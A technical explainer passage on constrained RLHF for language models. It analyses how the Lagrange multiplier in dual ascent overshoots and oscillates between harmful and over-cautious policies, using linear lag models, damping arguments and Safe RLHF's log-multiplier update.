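# Oscillating Lagrange multipliers in constrained RLHF for language models

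## The constrained training problem and its multiplier

Constrained reinforcement learning from human feedback (constrained RLHF) is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harmfulness of its answers under a set limit. It extends ordinary RLHF, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that this network scores highly. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. For example, if a user asks how to commit a crime, complete instructions follow the request better than a refusal but are more harmful.

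The simplest method subtracts harmfulness from helpfulness using a fixed weight that must be guessed. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) tried seven weights between 0.01 and 100 on Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, while 5, 10 and 100 did the reverse. GPT-4 rated even the runs with weights of 1 and 2 below one in which the training procedure adjusted the weight during training.

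That adjustable weight is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. The procedure raises λ while the model is too harmful and lowers it once harmfulness falls below the limit. λ can climb too high, making the model over-cautious, and then drop too far, allowing harmful answers to return.

### Reward, cost and the KL penalty

In constrained RLHF, a learned reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a helpfulness score r(x, y), and a learned cost model gives it a harmfulness score c(x, y). Dai and colleagues trained the cost model on human comparisons of which answer does more harm, together with a safe-or-unsafe label that annotators assigned after checking 14 categories of harm. The label fixes the zero point, so a positive cost means the answer is harmful and a negative cost means it is safe. Training can only limit harm as the cost model measures it, and the model matched the human safety labels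 about 96% of the time in the first round of training and about 85% in the next two.

A third ingredient keeps the model near its starting point, the reference policy π_ref. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model seen as a distribution over answers.) The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy π has moved from π_ref, and the KL coefficient β sets the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, training tends to exploit errors in the reward model and the quality of the language suffers. The full problem is

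$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d .$$

Here d is the cost limit, and the violation is g = E[c] − d, which is positive when the model is over the limit. Safe RLHF writes the constraint as E[c] + d ≤ 0, so its d has the opposite sign. In the notation used here, its limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third.

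The limit applies to an average over prompts and answers. Dai and colleagues began with a stricter requirement, that every possible answer be safe, and relaxed it because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this. A model can therefore meet the limit and still produce some harmful answers. Human raters flagged 2.45% of the final Safe RLHF model's answers on the evaluation set as harmful, compared with 53.08% for Alpaca-7B.

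Training used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round, the current model answers a batch of prompts, the reward and cost models score the answers, and a learned value function predicts those scores. PPO makes tokens that led to better-than-predicted scores more likely and the others less likely. (GRPO, a related algorithm, compares several answers to the same prompt instead of using a value function.) PPO also clips each update. In Safe RLHF, once a token's probability has moved about 10% in the favoured direction, moving it further doesn't improve the objective. A policy trained this way needs many rounds to adapt to a new value of λ.

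### The multiplier as a price

The Lagrangian folds the limit into the objective:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[c]-d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

For any fixed λ, maximising L is ordinary RLHF with the combined score r − λc, because λd does not depend on the policy. Suppose a full answer to a risky question has reward 5 and cost 1, and a cautious answer has reward 2 and cost −1. The full answer scores higher at λ = 1 (4 against 3), the cautious answer scores higher at λ = 2 (4 against 3), and the two tie at λ = 1.5. λ is therefore the amount of reward needed to offset one unit of cost. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) call the optimal multiplier λ\* a shadow price for harmfulness, which in economics means the rate at which the best achievable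 objective would improve if the limit were loosened slightly.

The solution of the constrained problem is a saddle point of L, a pair (π\*, λ\*) in which π\* maximises L when λ = λ\* and λ\* minimises L when π = π\*. The minimisation over λ enforces the limit. If a policy violates the limit, g is positive and increasing λ always lowers L further, so no minimum exists and the policy cannot belong to a saddle point. If the average cost is strictly below the limit, g is negative and any positive λ raises L, so the minimum is at λ = 0. Therefore λ\* can be positive only if the limit binds, with average cost exactly d, a condition known as complementary slackness.

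*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) states that such a saddle point exists when at least one policy lies strictly inside the limit. The result covers the space of all possible answer distributions, where the objective is concave and the constraint is linear. A neural network can reach only some of those distributions, and the objective is no longer concave in its weights, as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) points out. Actual training therefore aims for a saddle point that the result does not guarantee.

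Chittepu and colleagues computed the multiplier λ\* for a series of constraint limits. They kept a Llama-3.2-3B model frozen, drew 20 answers per prompt and returned the one with the highest r − λc, so training dynamics did not affect their values of λ\*.

| Cost limit d | λ\* | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
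| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | infeasible | – |

The two loosest limits are slack, and their multipliers are zero. Once the limit binds, the average cost falls with it but ends up to 0.14 below it, whereas exact complementary slackness would make them equal. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 increases the multiplier tenfold, because the model has almost no safer answers left.

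### Dual ascent

Nobody knows λ\* before training, so the usual procedure searches for it while the policy learns. After each policy update, or each batch of them, it estimates the violation from recent answers and sets

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + \eta g),$$

where η is the dual step size. With η = 0.1, a limit of 0 and an average cost of 2, λ goes from 1 to 1.2. If the average cost then falls to −0.5, λ slips back to 1.15. This is dual ascent; Huang and colleagues call it dual descent, because λ moves down the function that it is supposed to minimise. Safe RLHF uses a variant that acts on the logarithm of λ.

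The multiplier must not fall below zero. Huang and colleagues note that one earlier constrained-RLHF method omitted this restriction and so might not solve the original problem. Without it, the multiplier would become negative if harm stayed below the limit, and r − λc would then reward the model for harm.

A run in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) illustrates the rule on a language model. (DPO, direct preference optimisation, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.) λ rose while the cost exceeded the threshold and fell once the cost dropped below it. The run lasted only 20 training steps, starting from an already trained model, so it is not evidence for or against sustained oscillation.

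### How the policy responds to the price

The KL penalty makes the best policy for a fixed λ simple enough to write down. For a single prompt, setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero (with the probabilities summing to one) gives log(π/π_ref) = (r − λc)/β plus a constant, and therefore

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big((r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta\big)}{Z_\lambda(x)},$$

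where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the starting model with its probabilities tilted towards answers of high net score, and a small β makes the tilt steep. Take the two answers above with β = 0.1. At λ = 1 the formula multiplies the starting odds of the full answer over the cautious one by e¹⁰, about 22,000. At λ = 2 it divides them by the same number.

The formula also shows how fast average cost falls as λ rises. Differentiating its logarithm gives

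$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log \pi_\lambda(y\mid x) = -\frac{c(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c\mid x]}{\beta},$$

so answers that cost more than the average for their prompt lose probability and cheaper ones gain it. Multiplying by c and π_λ, summing over answers and averaging over prompts yields the cost sensitivity:

$$s = -\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c] = \frac{1}{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda}(c\mid x)\big].$$

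Chittepu and colleagues prove this for a single limit, and Huang and colleagues derive the equivalent for several limits, with a covariance matrix replacing the variance. Because a variance cannot be negative, a higher λ never raises the average cost of a fully adapted policy. Dual ascent therefore moves λ in the right direction, at least once the policy has adapted to it. Only the variance within a prompt counts, since λ can only shift probability between answers to the same prompt. A prompt whose likely answers all have the same cost contributes nothing.

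The sensitivity s varies with λ. As λ rises and probability concentrates on the lowest-cost answers, the variance can shrink, and s shrinks with it. The slopes between rows of the table above illustrate the range. Average cost falls by about 1.2 per unit of λ between 0.066 and 0.266, by 0.23 between 0.605 and 1.662, and by 0.009 between the last two values of λ. Picking the best of 20 samples only approximates π_λ, so these slopes illustrate the formula but don't test it. Still, a step in λ that greatly changes the model's behaviour when λ is small may have almost no effect when λ is large.

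When λ is far too low, the reward term dominates the objective, and the model answers every request as fully as it can, including harmful ones. When λ is far too high, the cost term dominates, and the model gives the answer with the lowest cost score, which for a dangerous question is a refusal. If a refusal also scores as slightly safer than a useful reply to a harmless question, the model refuses that question too, which is over-refusal.

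Chittepu and colleagues saw the effects of setting λ too low and too high in their frozen Llama model, where λ\* was about 0.6. According to reward and cost models, its chosen answers were highly harmful at λ = 0, and at λ = 2 it gave up helpfulness for a marginal gain in safety. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the same kind of output differed little between the three settings. The paper's explanation is that GPT-4o-mini does not separate the two qualities, since its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, against 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That is plausible, but the cost score may also overstate the change in behaviour a reader would notice.

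In principle, a fixed weight equal to λ\* leads to the same optimal policy as a multiplier adjusted during training. The fixed weights 1 and 2 may have performed poorly in Safe RLHF only because neither equaled λ\*. Another possible explanation is that the path λ takes during training affects the final policy.

### Convergence on average and in the last iterate

The standard guarantees for alternating policy and multiplier updates apply to an average over the whole run. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this average as a mixture policy, which keeps the policy from every training step and picks one at random for each use. After enough steps, the mixture comes within any chosen error of the best reward and of the cost limit, but the individual policies may not. If half of them are 3 units over the limit and half are 3 units under it, the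 mixture meets the limit exactly, but every policy it draws is either harmful or over-cautious.

For a language model, using the mixture would require storing a full copy of the network for every training step. Averaging the parameters instead is possible, though *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) says it is not for a large model. But the averaged network is a different policy from the mixture, and the theorem does not cover it. So, as Li and colleagues observe, developers deploy the last iterate in safe RLHF, which is the model that exists when training stops.

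The last iterate can be poor even on very small problems. Lu and colleagues ran a standard primal-dual method, which alternates between updating the policy and the multiplier, on a constrained choice between two options, and its policies kept oscillating. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) reports a small simulated task in which oscillation left the same method's final policy in violation of its constraint. Neither experiment involved a language model, and in both the oscillating method used a plain Lagrangian, with no KL penalty or similar term. With such a penalty, each value of the multiplier λ has a single best policy, but Li and colleagues argue that the penalty does not by itself guarantee a good last iterate, because the Lagrangian stays linear in λ.

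Developers can also save checkpoints during training, measure each one on held-out prompts and release the best. A checkpoint is still a single model, so the guarantee, which applies to an average over models, does not cover it either. The method works only if at least one of the saved checkpoints is a good policy.

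## Why dual ascent overshoots and cycles

Dual ascent adjusts λ based on the current violation, but that violation reflects values λ had many updates ago. λ keeps changing while the policy is still adapting to it. This lag can cause oscillation even if the cost model is perfect and every measurement of average cost is exact. Noisy or late measurements add to the oscillation.

### One cycle

Suppose training begins with λ below λ\*. The model learns to comply with harmful requests, average cost rises above the limit, and each dual update raises λ. The cost keeps rising for a while because λ is still small and the policy is still adapting to it.

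When λ reaches λ\*, the policy has been adapting to lower values, so its average cost is still above the limit and λ keeps rising. λ stops rising only when the cost has come down to the limit, and by then it is well above λ\*. The policy keeps adapting to this excessive value, so its cost drops below the limit and it starts refusing harmless requests. λ then falls, but the model is still over-cautious when λ passes λ\*, so λ keeps falling until the cost climbs back to the limit and the next violation begins.

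λ therefore peaks when the violation is zero, and it rises fastest when the violation is largest. If the swings neither grow nor shrink, the two curves are exactly a quarter of a cycle apart. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw this offset while training a simulated robot and recognised it as the mark of a badly tuned integral controller. An integral controller sets its output from the accumulated sum of past errors. Dual ascent does the same: as long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all violations so far.

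Accumulating violations in λ helps because a positive λ stops changing only when the violation is exactly zero, so if training settles, it settles on the limit. The drawback is that λ can fall only while the model is below the limit. If λ has overshot λ\* by 0.5 and η is 0.05, the model must run under the limit by a total of 10 units of cost, summed over updates, before λ returns to λ\*.

### A linear model of the lag

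Two variables are enough to reproduce the cycle: the violation g and the error in the multiplier, e = λ − λ\*. Near λ\*, a fully adapted policy would have a violation of −s·e, where s is the cost sensitivity. The actual policy closes a fraction a of the gap to that value between two dual updates. With primes for the next values,

$$g' = (1-a)\,g - a s\,e, \qquad e' = e + \eta g .$$

Both equations use the old values, as happens when training uses the same batch of answers to update the policy and estimate the violation. The model holds a and s constant and omits the lower bound at λ = 0, so it describes moderate swings around λ\*.

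To solve it, look for solutions in which g and e are both multiplied by the same number z at every update. They exist when z² − (2 − a)z + 1 − a + aηs = 0, which gives

$$z = 1 - \frac{a}{2} \pm \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{a^2 - 4a\eta s}.$$

If 4ηs is at most a, both roots are real and lie between 0 and 1, and the error shrinks to zero without cycling. If 4ηs exceeds a, the roots are complex and both quantities oscillate. Each update then multiplies the size of the swings by |z| = √(1 − a(1 − ηs)), so they shrink when ηs is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. In a real run, growing swings cannot grow forever, because λ has a floor and the cost of an answer is bounded, but they would not die out.

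With a = 0.05, s = 2 and η = 0.05, the policy closes 5% of the gap per dual update, and a unit rise in λ eventually lowers average cost by 2. The system oscillates because 4ηs = 0.4 is greater than a, and the swings shrink because ηs = 0.1 is less than 1. A full cycle takes about 93 updates, and each half-swing is about 34% as large as the one before. The table shows a run with λ\* = 1 that starts with cost at the limit and λ = 0.

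| Update | λ | Violation g | Violation if the policy fully adapted to this λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.195 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.285 | 1.97 |
| 18 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 29 | 1.02 | 0.72 | −0.04 |
| 47 | 1.34 | −0.02 | −0.69 |
| 65 | 1.15 | −0.32 | −0.30 |
| 75 | 1.00 | −0.25 | 0.00 |
| 93 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 111 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

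At update 29, λ is almost at the correct value, but the violation is still 0.72, more than three-quarters of its peak. By update 47, the cost has returned to the limit and λ is 34% too high. The last column shows the violation toward which each λ pushes the policy, and the actual violation always lags behind it. λ peaks 29 updates after the violation does. This is slightly more than a quarter of the cycle because the swings are shrinking, which makes each violation peak earlier.

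Starting λ at its optimum doesn't prevent the cycle. Stooke and colleagues point out that λ can still drift away, because each iteration only partly optimises the policy. In the linear model, if λ starts at λ\* with a violation of 1, it rises to 0.47 above λ\* before turning back.

Updating the policy first and then measuring the violation on fresh answers, so that e' = e + ηg', almost removes the danger of growing oscillations but has little effect on decaying ones. The swings then shrink by a factor of √(1 − a) per update regardless of η, until ηas exceeds 4 − 2a. With a = 0.05, this raises the limit on ηs from 1 to 78. Oscillation still starts at nearly the same point as before, and in the example the cycle takes 94 updates with half-swings of 30%.

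### What the dual step size does

The obvious response to oscillation is to reduce η. In the linear model this makes the violations longer and larger. When the steps are small but 4ηs is still far above a, damping hardly matters over a single swing, and the equations reduce to those of a frictionless spring. If λ starts with an error e₀ and the cost starts on the limit, then

$$\text{period} \approx \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{\eta a s}}, \qquad \text{peak violation} \approx |e_0|\sqrt{\frac{as}{\eta}} .$$

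Cutting η to a quarter doubles both. For the run in the table, the formulas give a period of 89 updates and a peak of 1.41. The true period is close, at 93 updates, but the true peak is 0.94 because damping removes a third of the swing before the peak. The exact results for other values of η, with a, s and the starting point unchanged, are as follows.

| η | Peak violation | Updates spent over the limit in the first violation | Each half-swing relative to the last |
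|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 14 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 22 | 71% |
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 46 | 34% |
| 0.0125 | 1.32 | 123 | 5% |
| 0.002 | 1.72 | never returns below it | no oscillation |

λ changes by η per unit of violation, so violations must add up to 1/η for λ to rise by 1. That total is 20 at η = 0.05 and 500 at η = 0.002, regardless of how quickly the policy responds.

Oscillation stops once η is reduced to a/(4s), which is 0.00625 here. Below that value, the cost approaches the limit from above and never crosses it, so the model does not become over-cautious. But the harmful phase lasts longer than in any of the oscillating runs. At η = 0.002, the violation stays above 0.1 until about update 725. A developer who lowers η to reduce the oscillation and stops training after a few hundred updates may end up with a model still well over the limit. A large η of 0.5 keeps the peak low, but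 the oscillation never dies out.

No single η suits a whole run if the slope s changes during it. In the frozen Llama model of Chittepu and colleagues, s fell from about 1.2 to 0.009 as λ rose. With a = 0.05, the largest dual step that avoids oscillation would rise from about 0.01 to 1.4. A step that suits a high λ could therefore cause large swings at a low one.

### Damping

The linear model collapses the whole policy into one number. In 1988, Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, analysed the same dynamics for a full vector of parameters. Their setting was continuous time, with an objective F(θ) to minimise and a constraint g(θ) = 0. (In constrained RLHF, F would be the KL penalty minus the expected reward, and the limit behaves like an equality while λ is positive.) The parameters descend the Lagrangian and the multiplier climbs it:

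$$\dot\theta = -\nabla F - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \dot\lambda = \eta g .$$

Differentiating the first equation with respect to time produces a term in the rate of change of λ, and the second equation replaces that rate with ηg. The result no longer contains the derivative of λ:

$$\ddot\theta + A\,\dot\theta + \eta\, g\,\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 F + \lambda \nabla^2 g .$$

This is the equation of motion of a mass with friction. The last term is a spring that pulls the parameters towards the surface g = 0. The damping matrix A is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the objective plus λ times the Hessian of the constraint. The spring does not stop the mass at the surface, so without friction the mass overshoots it.

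Platt and Barr proved convergence with an energy argument. With the factor η included, the total energy is ½|θ̇|² + ½ηg², the kinetic energy of the moving parameters plus the energy stored in the constraint violation. It changes at the rate −θ̇ᵀAθ̇. If A is positive definite, any movement loses energy, and parameters that stay bounded must come to rest with the constraint satisfied. The oscillation loses no energy in directions of zero curvature and gains energy in directions of negative curvature.

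The two researchers also described the effect of multiplying the constraint by a constant k, which makes the spring stiffer. As k increases, the parameters begin a damped oscillation around the constraint surface. With a still larger k, the oscillation becomes faster and takes longer to settle. *Analog Circuits for Constrained Optimization* reports the same effect in a physical circuit, where increasing the constraint forces made the voltages oscillate around the value that satisfied the constraint.

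In one of Platt and Barr's examples, the task was to recover a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column, from a noisy signal. The objective was linear, so its Hessian was zero, and the plain method oscillated without damping. Adding a quadratic penalty on the constraint violation stopped the oscillation, and augmented Lagrangians build on this idea.

The one-dimensional model above follows the same pattern. In continuous time it becomes ë + aė + ηas·e = 0, where a is the friction and ηas is the spring stiffness. The system is better damped when the policy adapts faster.

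For a language model, expected reward and expected cost are linear in the probabilities of the answers, so they contribute no curvature to A. In the space of answer probabilities, damping therefore comes only from the KL penalty, whose curvature along the probability of answer y is β/π(y), which is always positive. However, expected reward and cost are both curved as functions of the network's weights, possibly in the wrong direction, and λ multiplies the curvature of the cost. Platt and Barr's condition may therefore fail in weight space, and a high λ can make the failure worse.

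### The bilinear game

Removing the KL penalty removes the friction. The Lagrangian becomes linear in the policy for fixed λ and linear in λ for a fixed policy, which makes it a bilinear game. Li and colleagues use the simplest such game to explain why the last iterate of safe RLHF may be poor. In one dimension, one player picks x to maximise σxy, the other picks y to minimise it, and the saddle point is x = y = 0. With a step size α, simultaneous gradient updates are

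$$x' = x + \alpha\sigma\, y, \qquad y' = y - \alpha\sigma\, x .$$

The matrix of this update has eigenvalues 1 ± iασ. The imaginary part rotates the point (x, y) around the saddle point at the origin. The modulus √(1 + α²σ²) is greater than 1 for any step size α, so the point also moves outward. With ασ = 0.1, the point completes one revolution in 63 updates and ends 37% further from the origin. With ασ = 0.01, a revolution takes 628 updates and the point ends 3% further away.

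The outward drift depends on both players updating at the same time. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) shows that if the second player responds to the first player's new position, the iterates stay bounded for any step size up to 2/σ, where σ is the largest singular value of the game's matrix, and circle the saddle point without approaching it. Li and colleagues' general scheme for constrained RLHF uses the updated policy to update the multiplier, so the frictionless version of that scheme would also circle the saddle point. It would spiral outward only if the updates were simultaneous.

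Li and colleagues use this bilinear game to argue that a KL penalty alone does not guarantee a good last iterate. Their claim goes further than the example supports, because the game has no curvature and the KL penalty adds some. Whether constrained RLHF behaves like the game depends on how much curvature the penalty adds.

### How the KL coefficient sets the damping

An idealised policy update makes the answer precise. The natural policy gradient is a form of policy gradient that takes its steps in the space of answer distributions rather than in the raw parameters. With step size η_π and a single complete answer per prompt, it amounts to

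$$\log \pi' = (1-\eta_\pi\beta)\,\log\pi + \eta_\pi\beta\,\log\pi_\lambda + \text{const},$$

where π_λ is the best policy for the current λ. Each step closes a fraction η_πβ of the gap in log-probabilities. Lu and colleagues rely on the corresponding result for sequential problems with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy and plays the part of the KL penalty: each step reduces the bound on the remaining gap by a factor of one minus the step size times the weight of the bonus.

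For small deviations from the optimum, the average cost changes linearly with the log-probabilities, and this update matches the linear model exactly, with a = η_πβ. The earlier formula for the sensitivity gives s = V/β, where V is the within-prompt variance of the cost, averaged over prompts. A smaller β therefore raises s and lowers a, but their product, a·s = η_πV, does not depend on β.

The frequency of the oscillation depends on that product, so changing β barely affects it at a given V, but the friction is proportional to β. The condition for oscillation, 4ηs > a, becomes 4ηV > η_πβ², so halving β cuts the largest dual step that avoids oscillation to a quarter. In the worked example, halving β changes a to 0.025 and s to 4. The period only falls from 93 updates to 89, but each half-swing is now 64% as large as the one before, up from 34%.

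If β goes to zero while V stays fixed, the roots z become 1 ± i√(ηη_πV), which are the eigenvalues of the bilinear game with √(ηη_πV) in place of ασ. The game Li and colleagues describe is thus the limit of constrained RLHF as the KL penalty vanishes. With a positive β, even simultaneous updates converge near the saddle point in this idealised setting if ηV < β.

V also depends on β. In the earlier example, the full and cautious answers have costs of 1 and −1 and tie at λ = 1.5. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and the cost limit is 0, λ\* is also 1.5. There the variance V is 1 and s is 1/β, which is 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01. At λ = 1.6, s is still 4.2 for β = 0.1 but practically zero for β = 0.01, because the model has already switched almost entirely to the cautious answer. When β is very small, the expected cost changes sharply within a narrow range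 of λ, and λ can jump from one side of that range to the other.

In real training sets, different prompts have ties at different values of λ, which smooths the cliff. As β shrinks, fewer prompts are near a tie at any moment, so V falls and s grows more slowly than 1/β. The policy's response slows, so the damping still weakens. It is uncertain how closely PPO follows this account, because PPO does not take exact natural-gradient steps and its clipping limits each update regardless of β.

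### Convergence with small steps

Several convergence proofs show that curvature on the policy's side alone can be enough for convergence, even though the objective is linear in λ, as it is in the bilinear example. Du and Hu (2018), in *Linear Convergence of the Primal-Dual Gradient Method for Convex-Concave Saddle Point Problems*, studied plain simultaneous updates on problems in which one variable (the policy, in RLHF) has a smooth, strongly curved objective and the other (λ) may enter linearly. They proved that the distance to the saddle point shrinks geometrically if the step sizes are small enough and the matrix coupling the variables has full column rank. For a single limit, the rank condition requires only that at least one answer has a nonzero cost.

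However, the theorem doesn't apply directly to a language model, because it leaves out the floor at λ = 0 and the requirement that probabilities be non-negative and sum to one. It also requires an upper bound on the curvature, but the KL penalty's curvature, β/π(y), grows without bound as π(y) approaches zero. For a single limit, the guaranteed progress per step is proportional to the cube of the ratio between the smallest and largest curvature, which here equals the ratio between the smallest and largest answer probability. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and a guarantee proportional to the cube of that is worthless in practice. Natural policy gradients avoid this problem because their rate of progress, η_πβ, doesn't depend on how rare an answer is.

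Qu and Li (2018), in *On the Exponential Stability of Primal-Dual Gradient Dynamics*, obtained a similar result in continuous time for linear equality constraints, and noted that a discrete version also converges geometrically if its steps are sufficiently small. Their bound on the rate is the smaller of two terms. With one constraint, the first term is proportional to the speed of the multiplier and the second depends only on the curvature of the objective. Similarly, in the linear model, the error decays by a fraction ηs per update when η is very small, so a faster multiplier helps. Once the system oscillates, the swings decay by about a/2 per update, and for small steps a faster multiplier doesn't make them decay faster. For inequality constraints, Qu and Li had to modify the multiplier's rule. They conjectured that the usual version, which resets negative values to zero, does not converge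 exponentially.

Lu and colleagues come closer to constrained RLHF, because they use natural policy gradients and make only one policy update per dual update. Their proof tracks the gap between the current policy and the best policy for the current λ. At each iteration, the policy update shrinks the gap by a constant factor, and the change in λ widens it in proportion to the size of the dual step. If that step is small, the gap stays small, and the policy's constraint violation is close to that of the best policy for the current λ.

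The method is slow. To bring the final policy within an error ε of the optimum, the basic version of the theorem requires a dual step of order ε⁴ and about 1/ε⁵ gradient evaluations, so halving the error means a 16 times smaller step and 32 times as much computation. Part of this comes from the entropy bonus, which Lu and colleagues add so that each λ has a single best policy. Their original problem has no such bonus, so its weight must shrink along with ε. In RLHF the KL penalty is part of the objective, so this part of the slowdown should not apply. The method also shrinks λ slightly towards zero at each update. At the end it freezes λ and retrains the policy from its starting point, which removes the policy's lag but not the error in λ. In the worked example, freezing λ at update 29 would give a violation of −0.04, and freezing it at update 47 would give −0.69, an over-cautious model.

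An older approach, *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018), decreases the step sizes of both the policy and the multiplier during training. Each sequence of step sizes must sum to infinity, so that the variables can move as far as they need to, and the squares must have a finite sum, so that noise averages out. The ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's must also go to zero, so that λ stays almost constant while the policy finishes adapting to it. Under these conditions, with bounded noise and stable iterates, the policy and multiplier converge with probability one to a fixed point. A further theorem adds a learned value function of the kind PPO uses, which must learn faster than the policy.

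Unlike the proofs for curved objectives, this one allows a neural network, but it guarantees only a local optimum. That optimum is sure to meet the limit only if every local minimum of the average cost does. The proof also does not bound how long convergence takes. Dual steps of 1/k and policy steps of 1/k^0.6 at update k satisfy all the conditions, and the ratio between them falls as 1/k^0.4. If 4ηs is eight times a at some point in such a run, as in the worked example, and s is constant while a is proportional to the policy step, the run would have to become 181 times as long before the oscillation condition stopped holding. With constant step sizes the condition would continue to hold however long the run, and the theorem does not cover that case.

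Stooke and colleagues object to slow multipliers because the policy may violate the limit for many iterations before the penalty takes full effect. This happened in the run with η = 0.002. Slowing the multiplier relative to the policy stops the oscillation, but if the slowdown comes entirely from a smaller η, the model stays over the limit while the penalty builds up. Raising a, by training the policy for longer between dual updates, also brings the system closer to the non-oscillating range, but requires more computation for each change in λ.

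## How Safe RLHF updates its multiplier

Dai and colleagues presented Safe RLHF as, to their knowledge, the first combination of safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. Researchers still start from its constrained objective. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses it to test a new algorithm on a 70-million-parameter language model. Safe RLHF's training loop differs from plain dual ascent by updating the logarithm of λ and dividing the policy's loss by 1 + λ. Both changes affect how strongly λ and the policy react to each other, and therefore how easily they oscillate.

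### One training step

At the start of each step, the current model samples two answers to every prompt in the batch, each at most 512 tokens long, at a temperature of 1.2. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more common than they would be at 1. The cost limit therefore applies to answers sampled at 1.2, and the same model can have a different average cost at a lower temperature.

The reward and cost models then score each complete answer, and both scores go to its last token. Every token also gets a KL term, k_t = −log(π/π_ref), which is negative if the trained model gives the token a higher probability than the reference policy does. Safe RLHF adds this term to the rewards and subtracts it from the costs:

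$$\hat r_t = r_t + \beta k_t, \qquad \hat c_t = c_t - \beta k_t .$$

On average, moving away from the reference policy lowers the reward and raises the cost.

Next, PPO computes separate reward and cost advantages, which measure how far each token's outcome exceeded what a value function predicted. They give a reward loss L_R and a cost loss L_C, and the policy minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_R - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_C}{1+\lambda} .$$

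A token with a reward advantage of 0.6 and a cost advantage of 0.9 has a combined advantage of (0.6 − 0.9λ)/(1 + λ). This is +0.1 at λ = 0.5, so the token becomes more likely, but −0.15 at λ = 1, so it becomes less likely.

PPO's clipping is meant to remove the incentive for large changes in a token's probability, and it does so in L_R. L_C has the same form but enters the total with a minus sign, which reverses the clip's effect, so training code that followed the formula exactly would not limit changes that reduce cost. For example, if a token has a positive cost advantage, the loss keeps improving however far the token's probability falls. Safe Policy Optimization's *Lagrangian Methods*, which documents a library for safe reinforcement learning, combines the reward and cost advantages before clipping, so that a single clip can cover both.

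The policy also minimises a supervised loss, which is weighted by γ and not divided by 1 + λ. Dai and colleagues used the Alpaca instruction data for this loss because they had no access to the original pretraining data.

The last part of the step updates the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C .$$

J_C is the violation g, which Safe RLHF estimates from a moving average of the cost model's outputs. The paper does not give the length of that average, and it mentions neither a cap on λ nor a delay before the first dual update. The settings changed between rounds:

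| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cost limit d | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Supervised weight γ | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Policy learning rate | cosine decay | constant | constant |

Each round uses the previous round's model as its reference policy and trains new reward and cost models. λ restarts from the value in the table, so it does not carry over the violations accumulated in the previous round.

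### Updating the logarithm of λ

The factor λ_k in the update comes from the chain rule. The part of the Lagrangian that the multiplier acts on is λJ_C, and its derivative with respect to ln λ is also λJ_C. A small change in ln λ then changes λ by λ times as much, which brings in a second factor of λ:

$$\lambda_{k+1}-\lambda_k \approx \alpha\,\lambda_k^2\,g .$$

The dual step size η in the linear lag model becomes αλ². In round 1, it is 0.01 at λ = 1, 0.25 at λ = 5, and 0.0001 at λ = 0.1.

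OmniSafe is a robot-learning library by some of the same researchers. Its documentation, *Lagrangian Methods*, gives the ordinary additive rule. With η = α = 0.01 and a constant violation of 2, the two rules compare as follows.

| Change in λ | Additive rule | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
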